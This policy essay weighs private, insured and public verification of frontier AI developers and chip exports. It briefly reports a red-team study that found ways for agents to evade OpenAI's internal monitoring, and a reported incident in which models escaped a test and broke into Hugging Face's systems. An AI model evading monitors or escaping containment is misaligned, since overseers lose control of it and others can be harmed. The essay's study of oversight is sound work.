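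These strict independence rules show that BIS can build a private inspector into an export rule without waiting for Congress. But the laboratory only establishes what the chip is. Once the shipment reaches China, the rule relies on the importer to vet its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) places the difficulty at this stage, since buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits. An export auditor could in principle close this gap, but only if the Chinese authorities let inspectors accredited by the US government into Chinese data centres.

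### Licensed verifiers for AI developers

Part of the case for private inspectors of AI developers is that legislators are slow and often can't translate their aims into technical requirements. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) calls this a technical deficit. Governments commonly respond by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which creates a democratic deficit because many of those details are choices about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster innovation.

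In 2019, Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, first published the idea of splitting the work between government and private regulators, though they don't think it will work everywhere. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators compete to find better methods, and the government audits their results. A private bank regulator might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions, which Hadfield and Clark doubt a public agency would develop. It could also work in several countries with a licence from each, as classification societies do.

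Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Developers could seek certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. This is closer to how hull insurance works, since a developer that lost its certificate would also lose that protection. But people injured by the misuse would have a weaker claim against the developer, so the protection is fair only if certified developers have met a meaningful standard.

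How much a certificate means depends on what the inspector was able to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
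- AAL-2 involves more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

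Without a label like this, a reader who sees that a developer "passed an audit" may assume that the auditors would have caught a lie, though at the two levels now feasible they might not have. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, whereas a ship's certificate can last five years because steel corrodes slowly.

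### The FRONTIER Act and the states

The most detailed U.S. plan for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the House of Representatives. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

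To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests and methods. The developer would have to give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see a bad report first and negotiate. The developer would then have fourteen days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more to say whether the proposed fixes were adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

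The IVO would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A catastrophe is, roughly, an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The bill doesn't say how to calculate the benefits or the risks, so each IVO would have to find its own method.

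Supporters see this flexibility as an advantage. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft.

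An IVO's accountability under the bill would come almost entirely from the threat of losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. But the IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity is reasonable in that few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but it means that a merely careless IVO would risk only its business.

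The threat to revoke a licence is also weaker than it sounds, because disasters of this size should be rare. Hadfield and Clark's model works best when there are many results to compare, such as fraudulent transactions at a bank. Even a few hundred port inspections can be too few to tell whether a small classification society is better than average. An IVO with three clients would produce 18 regular reports in three years, and there might be no catastrophe to test them against. The bill partly deals with this by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments that try to reproduce an IVO's findings. If a second IVO did these assessments without seeing the first one's conclusions, the government would at least learn how often the two disagreed.

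The bill has made little progress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems. But *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists no action after the referral, and there was no sign of a vote by early December.

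States have tried smaller versions of this approach. Connecticut has opted for a pilot. California's SB 813, which failed, would have had the state approve private certifiers, and an early version gave certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning independent verification of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This would spare developers from answering to several state systems, but it would also remove the chance to find out which design worked best.

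### What outsiders found at OpenAI

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which gives some idea of what inspectors with good access can achieve. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. In these runs a model learns by trial and error from rewards, so they are an obvious place for unwanted behaviour to appear.

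The same month, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs and all evaluations for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

The work took two people three weeks, less time than a large company might spend on a financial audit, and the gaps were serious. No outsider could have found them by testing OpenAI's public products. This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for a compulsory system, because a company that willingly lets researchers look for weaknesses is likely to cooperate more than one that lets them in only because the law requires it.

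The finding about training runs is also a plain matter of fact, whereas inspectors could disagree about whether the new monitoring is good enough.

### Ship rules and long experience

Perhaps the most natural objection to certifying AI developers is that inspectors would have no tested rules to apply. Classification societies know from long experience what makes a ship safe, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI system comes to deceive its developer or escape its controls. Without tested rules, an inspector may end up certifying only that a company has the right documents.

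Advocates can reply that ship classification didn't start with this knowledge either. The underwriters' early register graded ships partly by the port that built them, a crude method, and the rules improved because people kept using them. The FRONTIER Act tries to allow for similar improvement. An IVO would have to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and would lose its licence if they became obsolete.

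This reply is only partly convincing. Underwriters learned from frequent wrecks, and a bad grading rule cost them money within a few years. AI developers have had incidents to learn from, but nobody wants verifiers to learn about catastrophic risk from actual catastrophes. AI also changes much faster than ships did. By the time an IVO has enough experience with one generation of models to write good rules for it, developers may have moved on to the next.

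The objection has much less force against inspectors who check whether a company does what it has promised. The bill requires an annual audit of whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework, separate from the IVO's judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate. If the developer promises in its framework to monitor every training run, the auditor can check the logs without needing a theory of AI deception. But because the developer writes the framework, it can make its promises vague and therefore easier to keep. The bill would have the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, and these would need to be specific enough for an auditor to find that a company had broken them.

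The case for licensing private firms to check compliance with specific promises is fairly strong, but the case for relying on their overall verdict that a developer is safe enough is much weaker. That could change if different verifiers' assessments of the same company started to agree, and if most problems that turned up later were ones the verifiers had warned about.

### What a count of chips measures

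Chip counting has a sounder technical basis, but better algorithms make it less informative. If developers learn to train the same model with fewer operations, a given number of chips supports more capable AI. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

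The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. On Kaplan's figures, most of the year's Claude models would apparently fall below that threshold. Anthropic could still be covered if it had trained even one larger model, but the bill's duties mostly concern frontier models. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms when reviewing the threshold, but only allows the threshold to be raised. If developers need less compute each year to build a dangerous model, the Under Secretary should be able to lower it too.

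The same trend reduces the number of missing chips an inspector can tolerate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 180,000 chips in 2026 would need 30,000 in 2027 and 5,000 in 2028. A large company could hide 5,000 chips among those it reports as broken, so an error that makes little difference now might conceal a frontier training run by then.

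Still, the main purpose of export auditing doesn't depend on how closely chips track capability. If a licence requires chips to stay in Malaysia, moving them elsewhere breaks it, whatever anyone can train on them. Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers use it to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. Knowing who has a million chips is therefore still well worth $2.5 million a year, or even $9 million.

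To verify a limit on capability, such as the one OpenAI has proposed, someone would have to test the models and inspect the training records as well as count chips. The chip count would only show which companies could plausibly break the limit and where to look. Kaplan's figures come from the training records, and outsiders who tried to estimate Anthropic's training compute without those records mostly got it wrong.

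## The case for insurers as verifiers, and whether they can price the risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that carelessly passed a dangerous developer could lose its licence, but it would not have to pay for the damage. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks a verifier will be careful only if its own money is at risk, and that proposals of this kind leave this out. Weil wants the government to require AI developers to carry liability insurance and to let the insurers do the verifying.

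### Weil's argument

A developer would choose and pay its own IVO, so an IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. Supporters usually answer that the government can revoke a lenient IVO's licence. But officials would need the expertise to tell a lenient verdict from a sound one, and the case for private verifiers began with the claim that officials lack that expertise.

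An insurer promises to pay for harm the developer causes. It loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. Its money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep watching the developer. It can also make further cover conditional on the developer fixing problems. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an independent firm that would answer to the insurer instead of the developer. This would resemble the arrangement at Lloyd's coffee house, where underwriters' subscriptions paid for the surveyors.

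Weil would make insurance compulsory because a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that liability doesn't deter it because it can't pay for the harm it causes. A company that would go bankrupt at $5 billion has little reason to buy cover for a $50 billion harm, since most of the benefit would go to the victims. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability. Insurance is therefore hard to combine with Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from some lawsuits, since an insurer has no reason to investigate a harm that nobody can sue over.

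Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the developer whenever it undertook a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights so that anyone could run the model.

Weil says the government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers are solvent, and that neither requires judging which models are safe. This is too optimistic about the minimum, because a regulator can't set it sensibly without some idea of whether a developer could plausibly cause $1 billion or $100 billion of harm.

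### Four precedents

Fire insurers backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), in 1894, when electricity was new and was burning down buildings they covered. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and people still trust its mark. Weil's explanation is that the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, so manufacturers want a test that buyers believe, whereas a rogue AI model may harm people who never chose to use it. This distinction is fair, but it also means that something other than insurers' money can keep a certifier honest. Governments also helped. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes have legal force only where a state or local government adopts them, according to *The Insurance Industry's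 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Weil's second example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to test and rate cars. The institute is good evidence that insurers will pay for honest technical work, including work that protects strangers, since it rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers' crash ratings and lobbying for airbags with helping to cut deaths per mile by 90 per cent over the twentieth century. Better roads, seat-belt laws and emergency medicine also contributed, so it is hard to know how much of the fall is due to insurers.

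A more important difference from Weil's plan is that the institute rates carmakers, while the insurers' customers are mostly drivers. A carmaker that dislikes its rating can't punish the insurers by taking its business elsewhere, but an AI developer could.

Boiler insurance is closer to what Weil has in mind, because the company that inspected the boiler also paid if it exploded. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has sold the two services together since 1866. Nineteenth-century boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn from the wreckage, and a cracked plate weakens one boiler in much the same way as another. An insurer could perhaps use similar experience to inspect a data centre's cooling or locks, but it would have much less evidence for judging whether a model will deceive the people testing it.

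Nuclear power is the best precedent for pricing a disaster that hasn't happened yet. American insurers formed pools to cover reactors under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, before they had any record of meltdowns. By the 1970s, according to Trout, they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. For a hundred reactors, it meant one incident every four years, compared with one every 200 years under the government's estimate.

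Insurance did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, even though American Nuclear Insurers already covered reactor operators' liability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concedes this point to sceptics but notes that nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without the insurers. After the accident, the operators set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An operator must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the mutual, and its inspection results affect its premium. Of the four precedents, this one looks most like classification societies and the P&I clubs. It also has a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute once brought about the removal of a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damning information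 to the commission.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

The standard objection to Weil's idea is moral hazard. People with insurance tend to take less care, so more insurance could mean more harm. Trout finds that insurance can still reduce harm if companies already had too little reason to be careful. In one of his examples, a fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it. The owner gets only part of that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gets most of it and may be willing to pay for the improvement.

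AI developers have a similar problem. A company that develops a better way to monitor agents pays the full cost, and its competitors can copy the method. If one company causes an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, the public may turn against all of them. An insurer that covered every leading developer would pay for accidents caused by any developer's carelessness, so it would benefit from safety research by any of them.

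Trout therefore favours compulsory cover for catastrophes only, from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, with no single developer controlling its board. He would not accept a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it isn't independent enough to act as a check on that parent. If developers would not form a mutual, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly. Trout now works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he finished this research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it.

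Weil and Trout seem to disagree about which risks insurers are good at. Weil expects premiums to be accurate for reasonably likely harms and nearly useless for extreme ones. Trout thinks insurers try hardest with rare, large losses because they can't wait to learn from claims. Partly, the two have losses of different sizes in mind. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, so a $5 billion accident could be a catastrophe in his terms and still be insurable in Weil's. But they do disagree about competition, which Weil relies on to keep prices accurate and Trout would give up so that each developer has a stake in the others' conduct. Trout's version is probably more realistic, since a competitive market needs more than a handful of customers and there are so few frontier developers.

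### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Their evidence is the history of cyber insurance in the United States. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to make that market grow. People in government and industry expected insurers to use claims data to learn which precautions worked, and then offer discounts to companies that took them.

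The market grew, but most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, and checked its security with long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had left it switched off for some old accounts. A thorough technical assessment would have caught this, but assessments cost money, and insurers competing for customers tended to skip them. Past claims were also a poor guide to future ones, because attackers change their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to large price rises.

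If AI insurers behave the same way, two developers with equal revenue will pay about the same premium even if one of them spends ten times as much on safety. Schwarcz and Wolff think assessing an AI system's safety is, if anything, harder than assessing ordinary computer security. They would rather have regulators require audits, tests and incident reports.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, and they now agree on certain precautions that every client must take, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press also credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making that precaution standard, and *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) says that cyber insurers encourage security by raising prices or refusing cover to careless companies. As for missing data, Trout points out that an insurer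 can cheaply attack a live AI model to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. He also expects AI risk to involve fewer cunning adversaries, except where an AI system schemes against its creators. That exception is large, since it includes several of the accidents people most want a verifier to prevent.

Trout also replies that even crude prices do some good, because a premium based on size still rises as a developer does more and so discourages reckless expansion. This may well be true, but it doesn't help the case for insurers as verifiers, because a premium that depends on revenue shows outsiders only that the developer is large.

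Both sides also accept that after some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, so as not to create evidence of negligence. This evidence is more awkward for Weil. An insurer pays for its client's liability, which isn't the same as the harm, and limiting what a court can find out may be cheaper than preventing the next incident. A classification society publishes the suspension of a ship's class, but an insurer that finds a serious fault at an AI laboratory might prefer to keep it off the record.

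Trout would address this with transparency laws and no-fault liability for catastrophes, under which victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. He cites American workers' compensation. After states made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. The cyber record supports Schwarcz and Wolff on what insurers do when governments leave them alone, but it doesn't show that insurers would do the same under a different liability law.

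### Exclusions and limits in 2026

Insurers are currently mostly trying to avoid AI risk. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses they can use. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a company's general liability cover if generative AI caused the harm.

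Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no plans to use the one it filed. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that in September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which leaves it unclear whether they would pay. By November, exclusions were spreading faster than new cover, according to Erin Kenneally, who was interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, so she benefits if they feel they need it.

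Some specialists offer cover and check what they insure. Munich Re agrees an error rate with the client and pays if the model does worse, and it evaluated one mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions and bear the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). These companies do roughly what Weil wants, but on a small scale. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client. They also mostly insure businesses that use AI for a particular task, where an error rate can be clearly defined.

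Frontier developers need far more cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone came to $1.5 billion, and its insurance didn't pay all of it. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

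Weil can reply that a voluntary market is weak evidence of how a compulsory one would work. But if the law only requires developers to buy insurance, insurers can still decline to sell it. Developers might then be unable to comply without something like Trout's mutual or joint pool.

### Why AI is hard to insure

In 1982 Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re set out nine criteria for an insurable risk. Five are actuarial. Losses should be random, the largest possible loss should be manageable, the average loss should be moderate, losses should be frequent enough to estimate, and the insurer shouldn't know much less about the risk than the client. Two concern the market. Premiums have to cover losses and still be affordable, and coverage limits have to be high enough to make the policy worth buying. The last two require the cover to be legal and consistent with public policy.

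Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied these criteria to generative AI for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. They found the main problems were the largest possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS says AI fails these three criteria, strains five more and satisfies one. Elsewhere in its paper, CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the three failures and says AI is at risk on the other six. The first version is probably right, since it matches Jia and colleagues' summary. The Geneva Association report also says that limited data make loss frequency hard to estimate now, but that losses should become frequent enough to meet the criterion in the medium term. It describes its assessment as subjective, so the exact count shouldn't carry much weight.

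The largest possible loss is a problem because thousands of companies use the same few models. Insurers normally rely on their clients' losses being unrelated, but a single flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from all the companies using it at once. The average loss is hard to estimate because past losses range from C$812, over a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

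The difference in information matters most here, because a verifier could reduce it. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers require model audits and third-party certificates, and CSIS wants governments to license IVOs partly so that insurers can see what they are covering. Weil presents insurers as a replacement for IVOs, but the two ideas are more compatible than he suggests. Shipping has always needed both surveyors who know about ships and insurers with a stake in what the surveyors find.

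### A $10 billion harm under a $300 million policy

Suppose a developer has a liability policy with a $300 million limit and another $4 billion that a court could make it pay. One of its models escapes and causes $10 billion of harm. The table shows who would pay for this and for smaller and larger harms, if the developer is liable for all of the harm.

| Total harm | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Nobody pays |
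|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | – | – |
| $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion | – |
| $10 billion | $0.3 billion | $4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.3 billion | $4 billion | $95.7 billion |

The developer pays for losses between $300 million and $4.3 billion itself, so it has a reason to be careful, but no outside party has a reason to check. Victims bear losses above $4.3 billion unless taxpayers help them. An essay in Noema points out that past that threshold the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm becomes.

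The premium reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. If $L$ is the harm in a year and $K$ is the limit, then a fair premium, leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, is

$$E[\min(L,K)] = \int_0^K P(L>x)\,dx$$

The integral stops at $K$, so the premium depends on how likely the harm is to reach $300 million, but not on how far the harm exceeds that amount.

If the $10 billion harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it adds $300,000 to the premium. A $1 trillion harm with the same probability would add the same amount. A containment system that held the damage to $1 billion instead of $10 billion would save the public an expected $9 million a year but wouldn't lower the developer's premium.

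Even the part of the premium that responds to the chance of the $10 billion harm is hard to detect. If routine claims over copyright and chatbot errors cost the insurer $30 million a year, doubling that chance raises the premium by about 1 per cent.

Weil accepts that premiums reveal little about extreme risks, but argues that the precautions against ordinary losses, such as preventing model theft and monitoring agents, are mostly the same ones that prevent catastrophes. He points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better containment would have helped in that case and might help in a much worse one. But an insurer will focus on the losses it expects to cause claims. The largest payout so far was for copyright, and clearing the rights to training data does not help stop a model from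 escaping.

### Proposals for losses above the limit

The most direct remedy is a higher limit. If the law required $10 billion of cover, the same 1 in 1,000 risk would add $10 million to the premium instead of $300,000, and the insurer would have a strong reason to investigate the risk. But $10 billion is more than thirty times the cover reported for OpenAI, and Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

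Weil also suggests shared residual liability, under which every frontier developer would pay part of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused. If four competitors each had to contribute $1 billion in the example, the unpaid part would fall from $5.7 billion to $1.7 billion. Sharing liability would also give competitors a reason to watch one another, but the nuclear industry's experience suggests that this may not be enough. In 1975, Congress required reactor operators to make similar payments, due only after an accident. Trout notes that they formed no effective body to police themselves until Three Mile Island. Companies can easily ignore a payment they may never owe, which is a reason to collect at least some of the money in advance.

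With a public backstop, the government pays part of the loss above some level. A US law does this for terrorism, with total payouts capped at $100 billion a year. A backstop for AI would help victims and might persuade insurers to offer higher limits. By itself it would not make developers more careful, and it could make them less careful if they expected taxpayers to pay. CSIS explains that it would also be harder to design than nuclear cover, because a reactor accident happens at one known site, while a faulty model may cause losses in thousands of businesses at once.

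Disclosure duties would fix the lack of information. Weil would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, including for harms they don't cover, and make them liable for false ones. This would also discourage them from hiding what they find. But it is hard to prove that an assessment is false. If an insurer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and none happens for ten years, we still know little about whether it should have been 1 in 100. A court could punish an insurer that hid a failed test, but probably not one that was merely too optimistic.

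Weil would let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the harm that could have happened. This would make developers pay for extreme risks while they are still solvent. But the court would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that did not occur, the same problem that makes the risk hard to insure.

The government would need its own experts under any of these remedies, and Weil himself wants public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. Compulsory insurance would still be worth having for harms of up to a few billion dollars, if insurers must disclose what they find.

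### Insurers and lenders with money in the chips

Liability cover pays the people a developer harms, like a P&I club's cover. Property cover, which is more like hull insurance, pays the owner of a data centre for equipment lost to fire, flood or theft. The insurer therefore has a direct interest in the chips, whatever models run on them.

A property insurer normally asks the owner what is at each site and how much it is worth, then looks at fire protection, flood risk, power and cooling. Some insurers send their own engineers to large sites. FM, a mutual insurer of commercial property, is well known for this and publishes guidance on preventing losses in data centres. But an engineer judging whether a fire would spread has little reason to read serial numbers. The insurer needs the total value to be about right, and usually wants proof of individual items only if the owner makes a claim.

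Diversion also costs the property insurer nothing. If the owner secretly sells 500 servers to a smuggler, the insurer has less to lose in a fire and still collects the same premium. It has a reason to object only if the owner then reports the servers stolen.

Lenders have a better reason than insurers to count chips. In 2023 CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, borrowed $2.3 billion from a group led by Magnetar Capital and Blackstone, with Nvidia chips as security. If such a borrower defaults, the lender needs to find and sell the chips. Loans secured on equipment therefore commonly include a list of the equipment, a promise not to sell or move it without consent, a requirement to insure it, and a right to inspect it. A chip-backed loan with all these terms would amount to a private custody agreement, though the lender might not use its right to inspect.

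The lender may also be able to tolerate more missing chips than a verifier could. Suppose a borrower offers 20,000 chips worth $50,000 each, or $1 billion in all, as security for a $700 million loan. The borrower could sell 6,000 of them before the remaining chips were worth less than the loan. That is more than Scher and Thiergart's modest cluster of 5,000. Chips lose value quickly, so the cushion would shrink, and a lender that discovered the sale would object strongly. But it has no pressing financial reason to look for the first few hundred missing chips.

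Lenders also care more about whether customers pay than about who they are. A forbidden user who rents chips remotely and pays on time helps repay the loan, at least until BIS finds out. A smuggler's front company that buys chips with cash has no lender to check it.

BIS could still use the records that insurers and lenders already need, by requiring owners to give it the same site-by-site list of chips that they give their lender and property insurer. Owners who want to borrow as much as possible have a reason to list every chip, so they would find it hard to also leave some out to train a model in secret.

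## The case for public inspectors

A government can pursue a smuggler's front company that has neither a lender nor an insurer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 records 232 seizures of goods, and 65 people and companies convicted after the bureau's investigations. A private export auditor who finds an empty rack can only report it. Officials also don't depend on the operator for repeat business, and some of what an inspector sees in a frontier data centre may be too sensitive to show to a private firm.

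### Nine auditing regimes

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined who does the auditing in nine existing regimes. They started with sectors that the United States, the EU and Britain class as critical infrastructure, chose those with especially fast innovation (measured by patents), and picked a typical product or security system in each. The regimes cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The online platform regime is the EU's, and the other eight are American.

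Auditing involves developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In the regimes studied, public bodies did more of this work when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, when the risks were uncertain, when checking was costly and when the information was sensitive. They also did more in markets with only a few companies, where there is less auditing to do. In aviation, officials take part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

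Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these conditions and a few others, such as public concern. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while radio devices and company accounts averaged 1.43. They gave advanced AI a range, from 1.7 to 2.86. The bottom of that range is close to financial securities, at 1.5, and the top is above nuclear cybersecurity. The score depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is, so the comparison won't persuade anyone who doubts that it is very dangerous.

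The study also describes what regimes do but does not measure whether they work. Aviation is one of the regimes with the most public involvement, yet the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most critical tests of AI models, especially white-box tests, which examine a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms would carry out audits of company governance, most security audits and black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

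Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. They scaled the number of officials who audit other industries to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from aviation's 1,800 officials gives an estimate of 600 to 900 staff, and scaling from the 40 in nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000. The estimate based on medical devices is only 100 to 200. They call these rough approximations and admit that an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

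We can also estimate the number of staff needed by adding up the tasks. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a single threat, such as help with biological weapons, may take up to a dozen auditors. If five developers each needed checks on four threats at once, that would take up to 240 people. A staff of hundreds therefore seems about right for testing models, but that doesn't include anyone to count chips.

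### Who may look inside a data centre

An inspector who counts servers in a frontier data centre will almost certainly learn about its guards, cameras and locks. One who also checks what the chips are doing may get access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies these can run the model. Some data centres also do military or intelligence work. Several of the obvious candidates for private inspection are not American. Bureau Veritas is French, SGS is Swiss and DNV is Norwegian. The US government is unlikely to let any of them inspect a site that runs classified work, and the Chinese government would be just as reluctant to admit an American firm.

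Officials with security clearances can go to prison for leaking secrets, and their employer doesn't sell services to the developer's competitors. But governments also give clearances to private contractors, who do a great deal of classified work. So for domestic inspections, secrecy is a better argument against using foreign firms than against using private ones.

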